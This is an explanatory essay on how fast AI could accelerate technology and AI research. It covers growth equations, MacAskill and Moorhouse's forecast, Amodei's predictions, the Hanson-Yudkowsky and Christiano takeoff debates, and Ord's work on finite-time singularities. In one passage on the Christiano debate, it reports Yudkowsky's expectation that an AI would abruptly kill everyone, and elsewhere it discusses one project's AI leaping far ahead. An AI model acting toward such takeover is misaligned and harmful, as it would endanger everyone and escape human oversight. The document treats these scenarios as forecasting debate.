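Faster discovery in general may require much less than an intelligence explosion, which depends on AI progress speeding up further AI progress. Once AI systems can do scientists' work, the world has as many extra scientists as its chips can run, and that number has been growing far faster than any human workforce. Technology as a whole might then advance ten times as fast, even if r is below 1 for AI software and no intelligence explosion occurs.

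MacAskill and Moorhouse make this argument in most detail, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think technology will more likely than not advance by a century in ten years, unless countries agree to slow AI down. The ten years would begin soon after AI matches human researchers, perhaps a few years later. They consider it fairly likely that AI will reach that level within a decade or two. MacAskill told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he takes quite seriously the idea of human-level AI in as little as three to five years.

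### A workforce that grows 25-fold a year

Human research effort rises by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the equivalent rate for AI by multiplying two trends as they stood in early 2025. The price of model output was falling roughly tenfold a year. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens from GPT-3.5, and less than three years later a better model cost about 4 cents. The computing power available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Developers who used both gains to run more copies of an equally able model could multiply the number of copies by 25 each year.

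At first, growth in AI research effort hardly affects total research effort, because AI contributes so little of it. It begins to matter at a point called parity, when AI contributes as much to research as a second human workforce of the same size would. From then on, total research effort grows almost as fast as AI effort.

They also write that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400 per cent and 4 per cent. Doubling times are a better way to compare compound growth. On these trends, AI effort doubles more than four times a year and human effort doubles about once every 18 years, so AI effort is growing closer to 80 times faster.

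Some of the inputs now have newer estimates, some higher and some lower. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for training threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues later estimated about 2.5-fold a year since 2019, while the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use implies about sixfold. The tenfold yearly fall in the price of running a model is near the cautious end of the 9-fold to 900-fold range estimated by the research group Epoch AI. But part of any fall in price comes from cheaper chips, which do not reduce the computing that each copy needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 1.35-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar, and removing it from the calculation lowers the workforce's growth to a little over 18-fold a year.

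### Where the 600-fold rise comes from

The next step is to convert research effort into technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same kind of equation as Chan and colleagues, but for the whole economy instead of AI software. Let T be the level of technology, measured by how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, and let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of T = c × E^λ × T^(−β), where c is a constant.

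They take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on growth between 1930 and 2015. With this λ, doubling research effort makes progress about 68 per cent faster. The value of β implies that ideas quickly get harder to find, and each time technology doubles, a workforce of fixed size makes progress at less than a fifth of its previous rate.

The ratio λ/β is only about 0.3 here, far below the level at which progress could sustain its own acceleration. The argument doesn't depend on a higher ratio, because the extra effort comes from chips and AI software, not from technology in general.

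If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 per cent. A hundred years at that rate multiplies T by about 3.5, and this is what "a century of progress" means in the calculation. Making the same progress in ten years takes two increases in effort:

- To raise the growth rate tenfold at once, effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
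- Ideas then become harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort must grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 just to hold the new pace. Over ten years that is 1.4¹⁰, or about 29-fold.

Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives about 620, which they round to 600.

This is somewhat too low. A century of 4 per cent growth multiplies effort by 50, not 29, and fitting that into a decade requires 48 per cent annual growth. The total is then nearly 1,100. If effort also rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, the equation implies that it must rise about 2,600-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a round figure of 1,000 in the rest of their argument.

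The gap hardly matters beside the growth they expect. They give two scenarios for the ten years after parity:

| Yearly growth | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in the largest training runs | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Compute for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | About 10⁷-fold | About 10¹⁴-fold |

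In the conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, there is no software loop, and the other trends have slowed by about 30 per cent. Research effort still rises ten-million-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would multiply the level of technology by about 50, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. A continuous solution of the same equation gives nearer 280 years. Their summary puts the low end of their projections at ten-billion-fold, which doesn't match their table, but the argument works with the smaller figure.

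### What would have to be wrong

Solving the equation backwards shows how far each assumption could weaken before the conservative scenario gave less than a century of progress. The limits below change one assumption at a time and assume that effort rises smoothly.

| Assumption | Value used | Value at which the conclusion fails |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in research effort | 5-fold | About 2.2-fold |
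| Gain in useful research work for each tenfold rise in AI effort | 10-fold | About 3-fold |
| Extra speed from doubling research effort | 68% | About 21% |

These margins are wide but not unlimited. MacAskill and Moorhouse correctly note that research effort would still grow much faster than it does now if AI's current growth slowed a hundredfold. But a hundredth of 2,400 per cent is 24 per cent a year, which in this model produces less than 20 years of progress in a decade.

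The fivefold growth in effort also has two sources, software and chips. If software stopped improving at parity, the growth in chips would raise effort a thousandfold by itself, enough for about 80 years of progress. If the supply of chips stopped growing, better software would have to supply all the growth, with no extra computing for experiments. The conservative scenario uses only four of the roughly 13 factors of ten that Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates for software, so there seems to be enough room. (Forethought is the research group behind the century-in-a-decade argument, so this is not an independent check.)

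The conservative scenario also depends on the software loop more than it first appears to. If AI systems do the AI research, their effort doubles 2.3 times a year while the software they produce doubles 1.3 times, which requires r to be at least 0.57. Davidson and Houlden's range for r goes down to 0.4. At that value, research effort would grow only about 3.2-fold a year, but this would still multiply it by 100,000 in a decade. The assumption about chips may be weaker, because a power shortage severe enough to stop training runs from growing would also make it hard to expand the computing for running models a thousandfold. Companies can spread copies over many sites more easily than they can a training run, but each copy still needs electricity.

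The form of the equation matters more than any of these numbers. With λ fixed at 0.75, every doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same 68 per cent. The historical data cannot confirm this, because research effort has risen only about 20-fold since 1930, while the conservative scenario extends to a ten-million-fold rise. AI researchers might first do the tasks that are easy to do in parallel, after which adding more researchers would contribute almost nothing.

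In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, so the proportional gain shrinks. If ideas never get harder to find, a ten-million-fold rise in effort lifts technological growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent. That is above the 15 per cent needed for a tenfold speed-up, but they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas do get harder to find. The case is a little weaker than the note suggests, because growth reaches 19.6 per cent only at the end of the decade. It averages about 10.6 per cent over the ten years, which is equivalent to about 70 years of progress.

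The calculation also depends on AI reaching parity with human researchers, because it treats AI effort as a full substitute for human thought in research. If people still had to do some essential part of the thinking, that part would limit the pace of research no matter how many AI researchers there were.

### Experiments take time

Research requires experiments and equipment as well as thought. Cells take days to grow, drug trials take years, and laboratories take time to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that technology would therefore advance more slowly than in the simple model, but they give three reasons to expect a century of progress in a decade anyway.

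One answer is that overall progress is an average, so the slowest field doesn't set its pace. Mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could advance enough to make up a century of progress even if medicine and high-energy physics made none. Fields that depend on experiments could also develop their theories, reuse old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. But most people would expect a century of progress to include advances in medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse also admit that averaging across fields is not straightforward. When a sector becomes far more productive, it can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, and further progress in it then counts for less.

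They also argue that abundant AI thinking would make experiments more useful. If laboratory time were the scarce input, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories. At first, people could run many more experiments in parallel under the direction of AI scientists, and robots could take over later.

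Their last reason is that AI researchers would have abilities that people lack. Evolution did not shape the human brain for science, but developers could train AI specifically for research. A system might spend the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics that is only five years old, or know many sciences well enough to carry ideas between them. This makes a larger speed-up plausible in fields where insight is scarce. These abilities would matter less where researchers already know which experiment they need and are waiting for it to finish.

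To allow for physical constraints, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in research effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They base this on another note, which weights thinking at 0.7 and physical labour and equipment at 0.3 because about 70 per cent of research and development spending goes on labour. If the physical inputs didn't grow, thinking would have to grow about 43 per cent faster to keep the same pace. If effort rose smoothly, the total increase needed would be about 75,000-fold, which is more than they allow for but less than a hundredth of the increase in the conservative scenario.

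The remaining margin can nearly disappear if two assumptions fail together. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that doubling the effective compute used in training roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. But one of their notes gives a less favourable ratio, in which halving that cost takes four times the effective training compute. At that ratio, the conservative scenario's 10,000-fold gain in algorithms makes models only 100 times cheaper to run. Research effort then rises 100,000-fold over the decade, barely more than the 75,000-fold rise needed if laboratories stay fixed.

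The weights also depend on the assumption that enough extra thought can always make up for missing equipment, though each further loss of equipment takes more thought to offset. An experiment that has to run for five years would violate that assumption.

The number of laboratories need not stay fixed, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster technological progress to lead to an industrial explosion, in which the chip production loop extends to industry as a whole. At present, a factory owner who keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to work them. If AI and dexterous robots did nearly all of that work, output could keep doubling without more workers. Growth would start gradually because people would have to help build the first robots. In one rough calculation, a $100,000 robot works five times as many hours as a person earning $50,000 a year, costs $25,000 a year to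 run and pays for itself in under six months. The calculation is optimistic about both the robot's abilities and the demand for its labour. In another example, automated factories need two years to copy themselves and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so, which doubles their number about every two and a half years. Fruit flies can double their total mass in under a week, which suggests that physics does not rule out much faster growth.

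### A fast decade for people who do not speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Second World War would last about seven months, and about 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. If people also thought and acted ten times as fast, history would follow the same course on a shorter calendar. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more interested in what happens if human thought and action don't speed up. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, thought that if the Americans had had to decide in 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

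Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' public notice of an advisory meeting, and it held the meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. If technology advanced ten times as fast, it would change as much in 15 days as it does now in five months.

### Amodei's compressed century

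Five months earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had predicted a similar speed-up for biology, based on how biologists make discoveries rather than on an equation fitted to the economy. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicts that the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine would fit into the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone on tasks lasting weeks, direct laboratory equipment, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

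He rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, which is what he means by the Singularity. Five things would limit such an intelligence: the speed of the physical world, the need for good data, the complexity of the systems it studies, human constraints such as regulation, and the laws of physics. He argues that intelligence can, over time, find ways around most of these, but not the laws of physics. For example, AI might develop tests on cells that replace slower experiments on live animals.

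Amodei bases his tenfold estimate on the view that more than half of progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring living systems or intervening in them. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same ones repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Many could also have come much earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI scientists could pursue them at once.

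The argument is plausible, but it is based only on successes. In hindsight, the clues to CRISPR were available for decades, but the equally promising clues that led nowhere are harder to count. If there were many, even very clever AI scientists would need laboratory time to rule them out.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both imply a speed-up of at least a hundredfold. He doubts the one-year case because he thinks scientists must repeat experiments and redesign equipment a certain number of times, which takes a minimum amount of time even when many projects run side by side.

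Clinical trials are the obvious obstacle to such rapid progress in medicine. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If a good drug took about a year from start to finish and companies tested many in parallel, a decade would leave room for several attempts. But Covid was spreading fast, so researchers could see within months whether vaccinated people fell ill less often. Even a perfect drug for preventing Alzheimer's disease might need years of observation to prove that it works. Amodei acknowledges this problem for anti-ageing drugs and hopes that better animal and cell experiments, or simulations, will give quicker answers.

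Amodei has since widened the forecast. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote of a century of "scientific and economic progress" compressed into a decade, and repeated his suggestion that the economy might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year. These figures don't quite match, because an economy that normally grows by 2 per cent a year would have to grow by about 22 per cent a year to achieve a century's growth in ten years. He also gave the software loop a larger role, saying that it had already started at Anthropic and that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. But he expected many of the effects on society to take a few years longer than the technology.

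Amodei's dates have barely changed, but he now presents them differently. In his 2024 essay, he thought the medical advances might come 7 to 12 years later on an aggressive timeline, between 2031 and 2036. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he predicted AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, which is the same period. In November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market flotation, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness could cease to be major unsolved problems in under ten years. *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the original timeline was conditional on powerful AI arriving first. Counting from 2026 makes sense only if powerful AI has arrived or is about to, and a company selling shares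 has an obvious interest in investors believing that.

The September forecast came with a possible example of the discoveries Amodei predicts. Mion reports that Claude discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. If it proves as useful as CRISPR, it would count as one major discovery. Amodei expects about one of these a year without AI, and his forecast requires ten or more.

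## The case that progress would speed up without a sudden break

Others share Amodei's expectation that AI will speed up progress enormously without transforming the world instantly. They doubt that one project would leap past everyone else overnight or that progress would approach infinite speed, though some of them do expect an intelligence explosion. They call the change they expect gradual or slow, even though some of the growth rates they forecast would be far beyond anything in economic history.

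### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether AI would advance in a sudden jump. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with a transcript of a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky defended what people now call "foom", after the sound of sudden expansion. In a summary quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he predicted a fast and local jump in capability, over weeks or hours, that would leave one AI far cleverer than anything else and able to quickly produce technology that people would need decades to develop. In the live debate he imagined a small team with new deep insights building "a brain in a box in a basement".

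Yudkowsky's main reason was that nothing in history had yet redesigned the process that designed it. Natural selection produced cats' brains, but cats did not improve natural selection. People have never used their discoveries to build themselves better brains either, a point he repeated in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. If an AI could rewrite its own design, the designer would no longer be fixed. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared this change to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of drawing the same sum every year. He thought such a loop would either fade quickly or explode, though not literally to infinity, because it would stay at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

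The bond is an awkward example for this claim, since reinvested interest compounds steadily at the bond's rate and neither peters out nor explodes. A reader of the post objected on more practical grounds that people would do all the early work of improving the AI, perhaps for years, and that even afterwards it would depend on the human economy for its parts.

Hanson compared the basement AI to UberTool, an imaginary company that develops tools that help it make better tools, keeps them secret, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. He asked why anyone who would not believe in UberTool should believe in the AI. The closest real case he knew was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could improve computer tools. By 1968 his team had shown the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even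 at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky could answer that Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains.

Hanson's other evidence was economic history. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he counts only three events that suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate of the world's overall capacity: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each time, the gains spread more widely than before. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. In the live debate, he estimated that farming spread about half through conquest by the first farmers and half through imitation and intermarriage by their neighbours. Edinburgh gained some advantage from its early start in the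 Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. Hanson thinks the gains spread more widely because information leaked more easily each time, so others could copy. Three events are a very small sample, and he calls them a useful but weak guide.

Yudkowsky describes Hanson as forecasting that the next change would make the economy double every month, which would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year. Both men expected very fast change eventually, as AISafety.info points out, but they disagreed about where it would happen. One project could leap ahead if progress in AI depends on a few crucial insights that its team can keep to itself, while the whole economy should speed up more or less together if progress depends on many small insights that leak.

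In 2011 Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, which do not exchange genes with one another, because each project wrote most of its own code and used little from the others. That describes today's field poorly, because developers share models and software on platforms such as Hugging Face. The image of an AI project in a basement is also outdated, since the leading companies employ thousands of researchers and run enormous numbers of chips. But such a company could still get far ahead of its rivals if it kept its best systems and methods secret, and Engelbart's failure is little evidence that it would not. AISafety.info reports that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement by human researchers may produce large enough leaps before recursive self-improvement begins.

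### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, stated the disagreement more precisely in 2018. In his definition, quoted by AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, so a slow takeoff would include several years of very fast growth before output first doubled in a single year. Bostrom had used "slow takeoff" to mean a transition that takes decades or centuries.

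If the doublings followed one another directly and took eight years, then four, two, one and so on, infinitely many would fit into 16 years. Growth that would reach infinity at a definite date is called hyperbolic, and AISafety.info notes that Christiano's slow takeoff ends in hyperbolic growth. He also thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely". His takeoff is slow only in that the world changes visibly before the fastest phase begins.

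Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that changes the world almost as much. Annual growth would then pass through 30 per cent on its way from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent. In a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would have nearly the same effect. He noted that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. He added that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80 per cent slower, and that chimpanzees share at least 95 per cent of the design of the human brain but have had far less than 10 per cent of the human impact on the world.

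The comparison with chimpanzees is the most serious of these. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers deliberately make each AI system as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still proves that a fairly small change in a mind's design can produce many new abilities at once, whatever the designer was aiming for. It does prove this can happen, but developers who can sell a half-useful system have a reason to find and improve the intermediate designs that evolution skipped, which makes Christiano's expectation more reasonable as a default. Even so, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

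Yudkowsky also objected to using world output as the measure. He expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone, partly because regulation would keep weaker systems from having much economic effect. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little, he argued, when approval and manufacture take most of the time. If he is right about regulation, AI capability could climb smoothly for years while output growth hardly changed, and then output could jump. Christiano's definition would count that as a fast takeoff, even though the technology had advanced without a break.

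Whether a takeoff counts as slow under this definition also depends on how quickly AI spreads. In a discussion of *A Slow Takeoff Might Still Look Fast*, one commenter supposes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that its output triples every year. If people produce about one unit a year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI also produces one unit, because the total then rises from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI produced almost nothing and the total was about one unit, so output has already doubled over four years if human output has grown a little too. This barely counts as a slow takeoff. If AI output instead grew fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only a third as much as people, and the economy would have grown by little more than a third in the four years before. That would be a fast takeoff, even though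 AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in both cases.

### A test for infinity

Christiano's shrinking doubling times, like Solomonoff's, lead to a finite-time singularity, a date at which some quantity in an equation becomes infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out exactly when equations for AI progress produce such a singularity. He finds that the conditions are harder to meet than the standard model of the software loop suggests.

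Let *A* be any measure of AI capability, such as software quality, and suppose that its rate of improvement depends only on its present level:

dA/dt = f(A).

At level *A*, a small further gain dA takes a time of dA ÷ f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

If this total is finite, *A* reaches infinity at the date t*. Otherwise, *A* may become extremely large but stays finite on every date. The function f(A) must also stay above zero throughout, or growth would stall.

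In the standard model, f(A) is *A* raised to some power. If the power is 1, *A* grows exponentially and never reaches infinity, but with any power above 1, even 1.001, *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. Anyone who uses that model will therefore conclude that growth faster than exponential must lead to a singularity.

Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A.

Here each doubling of *A* takes less time than the last, so growth is faster than exponential. But the time needed to reach a level *A* depends on log(log *A*), which rises extremely slowly and has no upper limit, so *A* never becomes infinite in a finite time. Log *A* grows exponentially, which makes *A* grow as an exponential of an exponential. If *A* starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, *A* is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years it is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros, which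 is still finite.

An equation of this kind could arise if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number, as might happen if researchers learned a little from one another's work. Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same equation, for the same reason, in a 2003 exchange with Vernor Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He preferred it because it avoids the infinity, and he thought he could already see doubly exponential growth in the historical record. Ord quotes him as finding it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

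On its own, this argument would not change much, because functions like A log A fall in a very narrow range between those that produce exponential growth and those that reach infinity in finite time. Ord concedes that even slight duplication of work, or ideas becoming slightly harder to find, could push growth out of that range.

### Improvement in rounds

The strip widens greatly once the equation includes the time feedback takes. In a smooth equation, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next, but in a real loop people or AI systems have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute to research. Ord compares this to a microphone placed too near a speaker. The sound gets louder in steps, because each increase must travel through the air before the microphone picks it up. With 30 metres between them, each step would last about a tenth of a second.

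He therefore replaces the smooth equation with rounds. Let Aₙ be the level of capability after *n* rounds and ΔAₙ the amount that the next round adds. The generation time Tₙ is how long round *n* takes. Ord's theorem is then:

*A* has a finite-time singularity if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ = ∞.

For *A* to pass every level by a definite date, the generation times must add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and their gains add up to a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, *A* never passes that total, however many rounds there are. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and by then their gains have carried *A* past every level.

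Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose two loops both start at *A* = 1 with a first round of six months. In one, every round takes six months, but the gain is the square of the current level, so *A* goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, then to 42. In the other, each round takes half as long as the last but adds only 1 to *A*.

| Rounds completed | Fixed generation time: months elapsed | Fixed generation time: level of *A* | Halving generation time: months elapsed | Halving generation time: level of *A* |
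|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 42 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | About 3.3 million | 11.6 | 6 |
| 10 | 60 | About 10²⁰⁸ | 11.99 | 11 |
| Infinitely many | Never | – | 12 | Infinite |

The loop with the fixed generation time has no singularity, even though *A* has 209 digits after five years. The smooth version of the same rule, dA/dt = A² with six months as the unit of time, would reach infinity after six months, when *A* has only doubled in the loop with rounds. The loop with the halving generation time reaches a singularity after exactly a year, although its improvements are tiny. Its tenth round lasts under nine hours and its twentieth about 30 seconds.

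This comparison also shows a limit of the theorem, because whether an equation contains an infinity is a poor guide to how much a real loop would achieve before it stopped. Any real version of the second loop would break down around the point where rounds last hours or seconds, when *A* was still only 10 or 20. The first loop would be far more dramatic for as long as it lasted.

A singularity does not require each generation to take half as long as the one before. Ord reports Moravec's finding that a singularity is possible if the *n*th generation of machines works *n*² times as fast as the first. If the first generation took six months, the singularity would then come about ten months after the start. If the *n*th generation works only *n* times as fast, there is no singularity, because the total time is six months multiplied by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on, a sum that grows slowly but has no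 limit.

Ord warns against confusing generation time, the length of one round of the loop, with doubling time, the time *A* takes to double. In the loop with six-month rounds, *A* doubles once in the first round and nearly eleven times in the fifth, so its average doubling time falls from six months to about 17 days. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but there is still no singularity. This matters for the shrinking doubling times that Chan and colleagues calculate, because their equation assumes that improvements feed back at once. When a doubling takes less time than a round, their equation overstates how fast progress can compound.

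A company's improvements may overlap rather than come in separate rounds. Ord covers this case with a smooth equation in which today's progress depends on the level of capability some fixed time ago. Again, growth can be faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity unless the delay shrinks to zero quickly enough.

He thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites its scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and manages its work. But if the model itself doesn't change, it will soon run out of useful changes to make to the scaffold. Improving a model's main training takes months, and designing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. Further automation might shorten each of these loops a great deal, but some minimum would remain.

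### From human speed to machine speed

If the generation time had such a minimum, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion would likely pass through several phases. While people do nearly all the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once research is fully automated and the generation time reaches its minimum, capability grows exponentially again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability nears some ceiling and growth levels off.

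Suppose that each round raises capability by half and that automation gradually shortens a round from a year to a month. Capability at first grows by 50 per cent a year. Growth then speeds up until capability rises about 130-fold a year, which is twelve years of the earlier progress in every calendar year, and stays at that rate. Somebody who measured only the middle period would see the growth rate rising month after month and might expect it to keep rising.

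Ord writes the last phase in its simplest form as

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where *K* is the ceiling. When *A* is a hundredth of *K*, growth is only 1 per cent slower than it would be without a ceiling. When *A* is half of *K*, growth is half as fast, and it falls to zero as *A* approaches *K*. This ceiling need not be the greatest intelligence that is physically possible. It could be the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or the best that anyone can achieve with the training data available. Progress might even stall earlier because of some flaw in the system that began the process.

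This course is a plausible guess, but it does not follow from the theorem. It assumes that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If the factor rose with each round, growth would keep accelerating even after the generation time reached its minimum. If improvements became harder to find and the factor fell, growth would start to slow long before the ceiling.

It would also be hard to tell from measurements whether progress was heading for a singularity. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in the first year and about 80-million-fold in two years, but it would never become infinite. Whether there is a singularity depends on how f(*A*) behaves at every level up to infinity, which nobody can measure. If doubling *A* now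 more than doubles the rate of progress, Ord considers that limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests that it would be useful to know how fast generation times are falling and how far they can fall, and that governments might require AI companies to report them.

### What is being measured

All these curves depend on the choice of *A*, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence. The strength of chess programs, for example, is usually given as an Elo rating, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to expected odds of ten to one. If a program gains the same number of points every year, its rating rises in a straight line, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so whether AI progress is exponential, or faster or slower than that, can depend on the scale a researcher chooses.

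Whether a measure reaches infinity depends less on the choice of scale. The logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit, so if an Elo rating became infinite on some date, the odds of winning would too. But this doesn't hold when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't.

Ord's example is an AI system that does a long series of similar tasks. One way to measure its reliability is the average number of tasks it completes between failures, and another is the percentage it gets right. Suppose it gets 96 per cent right at first and improves by one percentage point a year:

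| Year | Tasks done correctly | Average tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 25 |
| 1 | 97% | 33 |
| 2 | 98% | 50 |
| 3 | 99% | 100 |
| 4 | 100% | Infinite |

The system's number of tasks per failure approaches infinity in year 4 because its percentage correct, which rises at a constant rate, reaches 100% then. Perfect performance on this kind of task is rare but not paradoxical. Physicists call this sort of infinity a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the way they describe a thing and disappears when they describe it differently. Ord thinks time horizons have a similar weakness, since an infinite one would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. The system might still be unable to learn on the job or have original ideas.

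An enormous gain in software efficiency would give a company an enormous amount of AI labour, but the systems might still do badly at work with no clear way to score the results, because much recent training relies on automatic scoring. Ord therefore says that the standard models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

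Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, separated these two kinds of explosion in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). A mind that runs a thousand times faster reaches the same conclusions a thousand times sooner, which is different from reaching conclusions it could never have reached before. Hutter also pointed out that the change would look different from inside and outside. If a whole simulated society sped up together with its surroundings, its members would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. Faster thinking could be enough to compress discovery, because a thousand years of ordinary scientific thought would be very valuable even if none of it was beyond a good human scientist.

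### Ten times faster without an infinity

Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Ord that July, reports that Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. These are Ord's own judgements, which the theorem does not establish, and in his paper he concedes a lot to those who expect very rapid change. If capability would have followed some curve A(t) with only human researchers, he writes, then AI might make it follow A(10t). The curve keeps its shape and no new infinity appears, but each calendar year brings a decade of progress at the old pace. Rapid change does not require a sudden jump to that pace either. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson forecast that AI would progress continuously from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs to being able to do all of them in only about three years.

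Most of what people hope or fear from an intelligence explosion therefore doesn't depend on whether it is singular in the mathematical sense. A steady tenfold pace could even produce part of the local leap that Yudkowsky predicted. Ord notes that faster progress widens the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind. At ten times the old pace, a company six months behind the leader lacks improvements that would previously have taken five years.

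## The case that the slow parts of research and society will set the pace

Some computer scientists, economists and engineers expect AI to keep improving quickly but doubt the rest of the world could keep up. New technology needs trials, factories, permits and people willing to change how they work, and they think smarter machines will speed these up much less than they speed up thinking.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three beliefs that are often held together: that AI will soon speed up its own improvement, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Someone can accept the first and reject the last. Most people who expect a slower pace mainly doubt the speed of transformation, though a few also doubt that AI's self-improvement can run away.

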